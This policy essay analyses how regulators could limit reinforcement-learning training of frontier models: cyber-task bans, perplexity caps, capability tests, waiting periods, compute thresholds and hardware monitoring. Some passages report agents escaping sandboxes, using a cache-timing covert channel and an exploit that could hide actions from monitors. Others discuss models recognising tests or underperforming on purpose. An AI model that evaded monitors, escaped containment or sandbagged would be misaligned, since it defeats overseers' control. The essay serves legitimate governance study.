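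Ordinary debugging is just as close to offensive cyber work. Before training resumed, OpenAI had agents test its defenses, and one of the flaws they found, in the common data compression tool Brotli, let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the cause had already been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. A training task built from that fix would have had a snapshot of the code, a fault and a change that fixed it, like most software tasks, and reviewers would have had no reason to label it as cyber training.

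A rule could avoid judging the subject of a task by looking at what its verifier rewards. An inspector can read a verifier's code, and the possible rewards run from harmless to clearly offensive:

| The verifier rewards | Legitimate use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests that now pass | Repairing a bug | Understanding how programs fail |
| An input that crashes a program | Testing software before release | Finding a place to start |
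| A working exploit of a flaw | Proving that a flaw is serious | Breaking in |
| Access to a second machine from the first | Authorized testing of a network | Spreading through a network |
| Going unnoticed by monitoring software | Testing a company's defenses | Hiding an intrusion |

A ban from the second row down would remove a normal part of software testing. A ban from the third row down would cover tasks like those in ExploitGym, but defenders also use exploits to decide which of thousands of flaws to repair first. A ban from the fourth row down would leave most of that work alone, but it would not limit the skill of writing exploits. The tasks in the last two rows also have legitimate uses, since companies hire people to attack their networks to find the gaps. The customers in OpenAI's Daybreak Red program, who got the first access to GPT-6 Cyber, do this kind of work.

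Developers could also move a task up the table without changing much of what it teaches. A model could practice finding inputs that crash a program, which counts as testing but is a short step from writing an exploit. In a repair task, the verifier might run an existing exploit and reward the model when the exploit fails. The model would be learning defense, but it would have to understand the attack to write the patch.

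Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on OpenAI's defensive program put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly available models with the safeguards removed. A ban on training would go further than such limits on finished models, because nobody could grant trusted defenders an exception for a skill that the model lacked. But by the ExploitGym figures, defenders would lose about six points, the same small margin that makes the ban a weak protection against attackers.

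### Biology as a contrast

Dangerous biological knowledge is easier to separate from everyday work than offensive cyber skill is. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its openly available gpt-oss models. Few users of a general assistant would miss that knowledge. A comparable filter for cyber skill would have to remove a large part of ordinary programming, or the model could still work out most of the missing techniques from the code it had read.

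RL is also harder to apply in biology, because a program can tell within seconds whether an exploit worked, but checking whether a laboratory procedure works takes materials, time and skilled staff. A developer who wanted to train a model in dangerous laboratory work would have to rely on simulations or judges, both of which introduce errors. A limit on biology can therefore apply largely before RL starts, through the choice of training text, and later restrict a small number of specialized environments. The boundary is clearer than in cyber work, but medicine and vaccine research still overlap with the forbidden area.

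OpenAI and Anthropic have treated cyber and biology similarly. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes that OpenAI tightened controls in June, as its models approached the top biology level in its safety policy, and that Anthropic did much the same. But filtering doesn't address a model's willingness to help. A model that Anthropic deliberately mistrained gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader rewarded it.

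### What a domain limit can still do

A limit on cyber tasks targets a specific harm, while a FLOP limit treats a run on legal research like a run on network intrusion. It also places little burden on other training. If cyber tasks make up 5% of a run's rollouts, monitoring them at OpenAI's rate of 20% adds about 1% to the compute for rollouts, against 20% for monitoring the whole run. A developer knows which environments it plans to use before the first rollout, although it can't forecast exactly how long the answers will become or how capable the model will be. A register could list these environments and what each verifier rewards.

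Containment has the best support of the three strengths, because cyber tasks are risky to run. Anthropic observes that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce unauthorized actions, since they favor models that keep probing their surroundings and find ways around obstacles. RL on the same kind of task would reinforce that persistence. Extra isolation therefore makes sense even if the model would have learned most of its hacking skill elsewhere.

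Containment also has to get stronger as the model does. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it sent teams of agents to attack its own defenses. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found a way to exchange messages by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. Separately, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified that. A fixed technical standard for containment would soon be out of date, so a better rule would require the strongest available model to attack the defenses again before each large cyber run.

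Review suits the tasks in the middle of the verifier table. Reviewers could ask why a developer needs a model that writes exploits, who will have access to it, and whether a specialized version would serve better than adding the skill to a general product. OpenAI used a specialized version when it gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers, though Astra's own skill limits what this separation achieves. Such a review differs from the safety documentation that OpenAI wants before any frontier RL run continues, whatever the run's subject.

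A ban is most defensible for the last rows of the table, where few developers need the training, and for runs devoted mainly to offensive tasks. A ban would have more effect at a company that trains someone else's model mainly on hacking than at one whose general-purpose model is already strong. At the first company, cyber practice may be half or more of the run, and judging by the transfer table, removing it would eliminate a third to nearly all of the gain.

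## Limits on measured capability and on reuse of new models

If a ban on hacking practice leaves much of the hacking skill in place, a regulator could limit the skill itself. Developers could then train however they liked until a model reached a set level of measured ability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Such a limit would cover every route to the skill, including RL, fine-tuning and a better base model. It would need a measure that developers and regulators trusted, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about which one to use.

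### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety limits. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques make use of what this training produces. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he counts RL, prompting and fine-tuning among those techniques.

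Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Once developers met the milestone, the limit would lift and a further one would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date.

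### The arithmetic of perplexity

To measure perplexity, a researcher gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text is a line of code with four tokens, and a weak model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms add up to −4.61, so the log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. This perplexity is equivalent to choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens on average. A stronger model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a log-perplexity of 0.63 and a perplexity of 1.9, which are better because they are lower.

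OpenAI measured its base models on code from its internal codebase. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in this field.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning | 2.48 | 40% |
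| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | New abilities, of unknown kind | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 published models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer with a model at 0.76 would need about three years to reach the window of 0.68 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but about five months at the recent rate. A committee that set a first limit at 0.70 would therefore have little time to agree on the milestone.

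The steep part of the line may be partly a measurement artifact, as Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also objects that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS say that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. The table also doesn't show that lower perplexity caused the abilities in its second column, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

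### RL and the perplexity line

OpenAI's published figures describe base models before post-training. If the limit applies to those figures, no RL run can cross it, whatever its size, because the developer takes the measurements before RL begins.

Measuring the model's perplexity again after RL wouldn't help much, because perplexity falls when a model gets better at predicting what other people wrote, while RL rewards finishing a task. Suppose programmers write a certain line in two equally good ways, each half the time, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Its loss (the −ln p of the formula) is 0.69 either way. After RL, the model might give one version a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. It may repair code better than before, but its average loss on the programmers' line would rise to 1.20. Something similar probably happened when Shao and colleagues rewarded a small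 model at random and it became more likely to do what it already tended to do. Perplexity measured after RL could therefore move away from the limit while the model gained skill.

According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki lists as one of perplexity's weaknesses that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce it "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities". He defends the measure on the grounds that entirely new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction. If RL only brings out what the base model already contains, a limit on the base model also limits the result. Some of the evidence on small models fits this view, such as the model that doubled its mathematics score after training on one problem. The gains from training on code repositories fit it less well, since they had not levelled off at 5,577 repositories.

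In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would have continued under a perplexity cap. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from that log-perplexity and the model's release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52%, 95% interval 35 to 75%) would therefore have continued under the cap. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on web text, code or a mixture of other material, which answers part of Ord's objection about code.

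He doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies. Open developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which raises their scores without improving their base models, and this source of progress would disappear if a cap held the leaders back. However, companies under a cap would move staff and chips from pretraining to RL, so post-training would probably improve faster than it did in his data. He thinks a cap could achieve a halving at most, and this shift of resources is a good reason to expect less.

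OpenAI's history suggests a much weaker effect. The perplexity of its base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet the blogger nostalgebraist observes in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch AI's index started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the acceleration. A perplexity cap just below GPT-4's level would have prevented almost none of this acceleration.

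Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They still support the proposal because a first standard could later be extended to limit other kinds of progress. This argument is more about politics than measurement, and it seems right as long as nobody mistakes the first standard for a complete one.

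### The same number at different companies

Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits text. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 760 nats. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.76. If another's splits it into 1,333 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.57. The difference of 0.19 is more than twice the distance from OpenAI's mathematics results to its next expected jump. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.27 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that measure for comparisons between companies.

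Microsoft has also shown that base models from different companies can be compared. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819, about the level of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test made from one company's code wouldn't be fair to the whole industry, since OpenAI could train on similar code and its rivals could not. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset. Whoever held it would have to keep it out of every company's training data.

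A developer could also make its model look less capable on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. A subtler method is to have the model give a probability of 10^−20 to one token in every thousand. This would raise its log-perplexity by about 0.046, enough to move it from 0.76 to just over 0.80. An auditor could find that trick by looking at the loss on each token. It is harder to tell whether a company is cheating when it changes its tokenizer or trains on something other than predicting the next token, because it may have good technical reasons for either.

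A cap on perplexity would not stop a company from discovering better pretraining methods and keeping them for later. If someone stole those methods, or the limit was relaxed, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused methods an overhang, and they would prefer a rule that also restricts research on pretraining methods. Log-perplexity also can't reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. As models approach this floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in log-perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability, so regulators would have to set successive limits closer and closer together.

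### Tests of dangerous skills

The alternative is to test for the feared ability directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, does this with two levels. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, so the Critical level can affect an RL run that is still under way.

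These levels describe the harm, which makes them much easier to justify than a log-perplexity of 0.70. But they don't provide a number, so someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and whether a laboratory target is hardened enough to count. OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra before it had concluded that the model was Critical. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test, but it leaves the timing to the company's judgment.

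A test detects a capability only after the model has gained it, and PYMNTS notes that developers often learn what a model can do only once they have built it. This is less serious for RL than it sounds, because a developer can pause a run at intervals, test the model, and go back to earlier weights if it has gone too far, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. How far a model can overshoot depends on how much it learns between tests, so spacing the tests by RL FLOPs still matters. Going back doesn't undo a theft of the weights or an attack the model carried out during training. Perplexity has an advantage here, because pretraining software computes a closely related loss throughout a run and researchers can forecast it from smaller runs.

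Tests of behavior also depend on the model's cooperation. A model might refuse a cyber task, recognize the test and behave unusually well, or underperform deliberately. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models become more aware of being tested or trained. Refusals are the easiest of these problems to handle, because the developer can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. To check for deliberate underperformance, an evaluator can briefly train a copy of the model on the dangerous task and see how quickly its score rises. Larsen and colleagues suggest the same kind of training to draw out hidden abilities when a company disguises a low perplexity. The results of this training aren't conclusive, and a regulator would have to do the training that a domain ban forbids.

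Benchmarks saturate quickly, and Pachocki gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports his view that there is now little sense in comparing older and newer models on current benchmarks. Saturation is a greater problem for ranking models than for enforcing a threshold. If the rule is that a model may not exceed 40% on a test, it doesn't matter that later models would score 100%. Saturation matters when the dangerous level of capability is beyond what the test can measure, and evaluators then need a harder test before models reach that level. Open Philanthropy, which had funded benchmarks used by government testers, concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play.

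High benchmark scores can also overstate capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI to argue that models do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. He attributes this to benchmark tasks having results that a program can judge as success or failure, while real work is messier. A threshold on benchmark scores would then take effect too early, which is tolerable for a trigger. The problem probably applies less to hacking than to most work, because an exploit either runs or doesn't, in a real attack as in a test.

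### Amodei's conditional block

Anthropic favors capability evaluations over perplexity, though Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a concrete metric. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his position on 30 November in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or further training if they judged the risk unacceptable.

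ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the central condition, that the block applies to models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under Amodei's proposal, a company whose safeguards kept pace could therefore continue past any threshold while a company with weaker safeguards waited. Pachocki's limit would also lift when safety research reached a milestone, but every developer would wait for that milestone. Amodei's proposal rewards investment in safety, but it also gives every company a reason to argue that its own safeguards are sufficient, so the independence of the testers is very important.

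Amodei applied a version of this to his own company, saying that Anthropic would extend its six-week delay to pretraining if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The company is also assessing significant new algorithms for safety and monitorability before it uses them in training. A perplexity cap would not restrict methods in this way.

Larsen and colleagues' idea of an overhang also applies here, because a blocked model still exists and a company that broke the rule could use it immediately. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes a related design that would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous and then give companies incentives to shift resources. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company can shift its chips back, causing a burst of progress.

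### The waiting period

Amodei proposes in his essay that a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should not help with research on future models for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day restriction after training each model that advances the frontier, and may lengthen it. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

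The waiting period restricts a feedback loop in which each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. For a fixed time, researchers cannot use the new model in that research, though they can still use the previous one. The waiting period does not limit the FLOPs, environments or tasks in any run.

A simple calculation shows when it matters. Suppose the research behind the next model would take 120 days with the old model's help, and the new model makes the remaining research s times as fast. With a waiting period of W days, the research takes:

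W + (120 − W) / s

| Speed-up from the new model, s | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 days | 102 | 110 | 115 |
| 2 | 60 days | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| 5 | 24 days | 35 | 72 | 96 |

When the new model adds little, even a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 15 days. When it makes research five times as fast, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. The rule therefore has little effect while the loop is weak and becomes more restrictive as the loop gets stronger, and nobody has to measure the loop's strength. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be noticeable only if its models were speeding up research a great deal. The calculation leaves out the training run, which takes time whether or not there is a waiting period. A developer that ran it during the wait would lose less time than the table suggests.

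The current strength of the loop is disputed. METR, which Anthropic allowed to study its internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL was the cause. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same effect arriving later. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, but he expects AI to contribute fundamental advances as soon as 2027. If nostalgebraist is right, a waiting period would have slowed Anthropic very little in 2026, and a limit on RL would have slowed it more. A waiting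 period might still be worth having in place before 2027.

Competition explains the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90. Amodei calls even a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most. A company that alone waited 90 days could lose its whole lead over its nearest rival. He therefore wants a law, and considers voluntary commitments insufficient because one company that ignores them can endanger everyone.

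The waiting period is hard to define for RL because a developer may keep training the same base model through many rounds, so it isn't obvious when a new model exists and the 14 days begin. If each round adds a little, none may count as "significantly" more capable. The rule would also have to specify whether a new model may score rollouts or write environments for its successor, since either could improve the successor as much as research does. The exemption for safety work creates a similar loophole, because repairing environments that reward cheating is safety work by any reasonable definition and also makes the next RL run more productive.

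## What developers could substitute and what an outsider could check

A developer facing any one of these limits can look for another way to train the same skill. Three invented runs help compare the limits. Run A uses 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 mathematics tasks. Run B uses 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 varied software tasks with strong verifiers. Run C uses 10^24 FLOP on 500 exploit-writing tasks and starts from a strong base model. Run C is probably the most dangerous, because it trains only on attacking systems. Run A is probably the least dangerous, because the models that Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics barely improved at code.

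The levels in the table are also invented, except for MIRI's cap on post-training and the spending trigger, which comes from a proposal to regulate firms. "Yes" means the limit would stop the run or require a test or review.

| Limit | A | B | C | Reason for each miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL FLOPs above 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | B and C are too small |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP (MIRI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
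| Effective compute above 5 × 10^25, if B and C use methods six times as good as the reference | Yes | Yes | No | C counts as only 6 × 10^24 |
| More than 10,000 tasks | Yes | No | No | B and C have few tasks |
| New tests for each new kind of environment | No | Yes | Yes | The developer of A has used mathematics before |
| Minimum standard for verifiers | No | No | No | All three have reliable verifiers, since an exploit either works or fails |
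| Ban on exploit-writing tasks | No | No | Yes | A and B contain no such tasks |
| Perplexity cap on the base model | No | No | No | The developer measures perplexity before RL begins |
| Threshold on a cyber test | No | Perhaps | Yes | Mathematics adds little hacking skill, and nobody has published how much software practice adds |
| Firm spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Probably | Depends on the firm | Depends on the firm | A small firm could afford C |

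As a FLOP limit is lowered, it covers the runs in roughly the reverse order of danger, with the less dangerous ones first. A limit low enough to cover run C also covers a lot of harmless work, including the RL for Thomson Reuters' large legal model, which used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI accepts this. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for thresholds far below the compute used to train today's strongest models, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. MIRI's cap is meant to halt progress in general, so it doesn't have to separate dangerous runs from safe ones.

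Dividing FLOPs by tasks doesn't distinguish the three runs either, because each uses 2 × 10^21 FLOP per task. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns once from each rollout, this is enough for about 156,000 mathematics rollouts of 16,000 tokens or 2,500 software rollouts of a million tokens. A developer who goes through its tasks 50 to 100 times, with 16 attempts each time, makes 800 to 1,600 rollouts per task. Runs B and C would be slightly above that range. Run A would be at about a hundred times the top of the range, so the model would probably learn nothing from most of its FLOPs.

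The firm's size matters because run C is cheap. Run A would cost about $600 million, run B $60 million and run C $6 million, assuming Nvidia's B200 chips at 10% utilization and the $5 per GPU-hour that Thomson Reuters' figures imply.

### Legitimate ways round a limit

Developers already use all of the following methods for commercial reasons, so a regulator couldn't treat any of them as evidence of bad faith.

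A developer can compensate for less RL by letting the finished model think for longer. By Ord's rule of thumb, cutting run A to 10^25 FLOP could be offset by answers about 3.2 times as long. If the model would otherwise write 10,000 tokens per answer, the 9 × 10^25 FLOP saved would equal the compute needed for the extra thinking in about 21 billion answers. Training compute would fall by 90%, while performance would stay much the same for users willing to pay for longer answers. This works only on problems the model could solve by thinking for longer. It also makes each use more expensive, which would discourage mass misuse more than a single well-funded attack.

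Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to reach high capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and letting a model think longer. Only longer thinking needs no additional training.

A company with access to a stronger model can train on its outputs instead of running RL. Suppose the model from run C wrote 10 billion tokens of worked exploits, and a second company trained a student model of the same size on them once. As in the earlier example of distillation, this would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 8% of MIRI's post-training cap. The EU's count would leave out run C. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and discarded branches of development, because developers could otherwise keep much of their work out of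 the total. Counting the teacher would put the student over the cap. But if the second company bought its access as an ordinary customer, it wouldn't know how much compute the teacher had used.

A third substitute is supervised training on successful rollouts. The developer has the model attempt each task many times, keeps the attempts that pass, and trains on those as if they were worked examples. With G tokens of rollouts, P parameters and a pass rate of 2%, this costs

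2PG + 6PG × 0.02 = 2.12PG

compared with 8PG for RL that learns from every rollout. The model learns nothing directly from its failures, so it may need more rollouts for the same gain. A rule that counted only weight updates would record 0.12PG, or 6% of the work. A rule that named particular RL algorithms would miss the method altogether. The definition therefore has to cover any training on a model's own scored attempts.

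Developers could respond to a limit on the number of tasks by using more FLOPs per task. If a rule allowed 1,000 tasks, the developer of run B could keep the best fifth of its 5,000 and use five times as much compute on each. The loss of variety would probably hurt performance, judging by the steady gains from adding code repositories. Run C's developer would not need to change anything.

A ban on exploit-writing would lead run C's developer to train on a neighboring domain, such as repairing the same flaws. Under the transfer formula used earlier for cyber training, a run consisting only of cyber tasks keeps a fraction of its gain equal to the transfer rate. At a rate of 0.5, the developer would keep half the gain with the same FLOPs and could recover some of the rest by using more. At 0.1, it would keep a tenth, and the ban would work quite well. The developer could also combine methods,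 for example by training the model on repairs and then letting it think for longer when it looks for flaws.

### What an outsider can observe

Caputo (2025) describes how regulators could monitor pretraining from outside by tracking chips and energy, and use scaling laws to roughly predict the model's capabilities. RL also needs chips and energy, but capabilities are much harder to predict, and smaller runs are harder to find. If the hypothetical runs A, B and C each lasted 30 days at 10% utilization, they would need about 170,000, 17,000 and 1,700 B200 chips, respectively.

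Long runs can use even fewer chips. MIRI calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days. At 10% utilization, the same work would take 160 chips. MIRI thinks a two-year run might be detected because it is unusually long, but concedes that a cluster of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as the most readily available source. These records already show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, propose that cloud companies watch for customers approaching a threshold without looking at their data or code. This would miss companies that own their data centers and could miss customers that split their work among several providers. Counters built into chips would cover both cases, but Ansari reports estimates of 18 months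 to four years to develop them and another four years for them to come into wide use, which would be between late 2031 and 2034.

The amount of compute a company used doesn't show whether it was training a model or serving customers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for physical differences between the two. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the power cables of a single chip and recorded the current while it ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, since inference has no such step. The method needs physical access to the chip.

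*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead trains a monitor only on permitted work and has it flag everything else. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded intervals of prohibited training. This result depends on honest recordings of the permitted work, and a monitor trained on corrupted ones could fail without anyone noticing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied detecting training with a single power meter for a whole facility, which would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Training on many chips repeats a cycle of calculation and communication about once a second, which shows up in the power draw. In simulations, their detector found at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. Operators could sometimes hide training, but this usually took a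 lot of extra compute. They haven't tested the method on a real data center, and they point out that it detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so large batches of inference can look similar.

Older proposals relied on other signs of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers numerical precision unreliable, because developers also train in low precision. It considers monitoring whether weights change in a chip's memory more promising, and estimates that this could be ready within three years. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows.

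Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues tested an RL run, which is likely to be harder to recognize. Most of the chip time in RL goes to generating text (rollouts), as a chatbot does for its customers. Some developers generate rollouts on one group of chips and update the weights on another. If rollouts took 90% of the chip time, an inspector who counted only the chips that appeared to be training would miss nine-tenths of the run. If the same chips do both jobs, a short recording could capture only rollouts.

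The chips that generate rollouts in RL receive new weights after every update, while a chatbot's servers can run for weeks on the same weights. Monitoring memory for weight changes may therefore help an outsider detect RL, although nobody seems to have tried it.

Declarations can fill some of the gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a hash and a time for all data entering or leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests re-running samples of the declared work and requiring any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. That requirement could expose a secret RL run when the company uses the resulting model at scale.

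An inspector cannot use any of these methods to determine what a task teaches a model. A declared run on exploit-writing looks the same in power readings as one on software repair, and the device in the fingerprinting proposal does not check whether the declared work is allowed.

| Quantity | What an outsider can check | What needs access inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| RL FLOPs | Upper limits from chips and power | The split between RL and other work |
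| Effective compute | Only the FLOPs | The multiplier for better methods |
| Environments and tasks | Some purchases from suppliers | Files, hashes and records of use |
| Verifiers | Nothing | Code and samples of accepted rollouts |
| Training domain | Nothing | The tasks and what their verifiers reward |
| Capability | Tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models |

Checking a limit on most of these quantities therefore requires evaluators working inside the company. OpenAI's four outside assessors have access by contract, which a company can end more easily than a legal duty.

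### Schemes that combine limits

Since each quantity misses something, many proposals use FLOPs only to select runs for closer examination. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". LawAI has also told California's policy advisers that compute thresholds need to be updated regularly and used alongside other tools. The advisers' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), similarly describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary and says each one should match the policy's aim.

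Experts agree more on having several thresholds than on basing them on compute. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), participants generally wanted separate thresholds for closer scrutiny, extra safeguards, pauses and release, with different measures for each. They also didn't want companies or governments to set the thresholds alone. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers are still divided: some accept compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. It suggests that a threshold combining compute and test results might be better than one based on either alone.

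MIRI's scheme combines several limits because it aims to stop development, not to sort training runs into categories. Besides its caps, it would require developers to declare any training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance, and use only methods that existed before the agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that such schemes also restrict research because progress would otherwise continue through better data and algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checking the research restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and inspections, which it considers feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. It also acknowledges that a discovery that made much better use of fine-tuning or longer thinking could undermine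 the agreement with little warning.

A layered scheme for RL could borrow from these proposals and from companies' practice in 2026. Developers would register every run above 10^23 FLOP and test the model at that threshold and at each doubling of compute. Reviewers would sample environments and verifiers, and outside evaluators would work inside the company. Exploit-writing would need containment and approval whatever the size of the run. Run A would go through ten rounds of tests, run B seven and run C four. Run C would also need approval before its first rollout, which a FLOP trigger alone wouldn't require.

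The obvious objection is that testing would delay training. If training stopped for three days at each round, run A would lose 30 days, doubling its length, and its idle chips would cost about $60 million a round. Testers could examine a saved copy while training continued, but run A would reach 10^23 FLOP after 43 minutes and its first seven rounds would all fall within two days, so most of the tests would be due before the first results arrived. A developer could avoid this by doing the early part of the run on fewer chips, as OpenAI did when it held back its largest planned run and tested at a smaller scale. That also takes time, but it leaves the other chips free for other work.

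Critics also doubt that more layers bring more precision. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that treating AI as a single object can justify sweeping oversight for any risk, and that many interventions look less precise once one separates the parts of the system they act on. It also doubts the value of licensed outside verifiers. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, warns that a line can be broad enough to burden harmless models or narrow enough to miss risky ones.

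A layered scheme can solve part of this problem, because only the runs selected by a simpler check have to go through the more demanding ones. Developers can at least plan for a published rule, and leaving the criteria undefined doesn't guarantee quick releases either. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was by August regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

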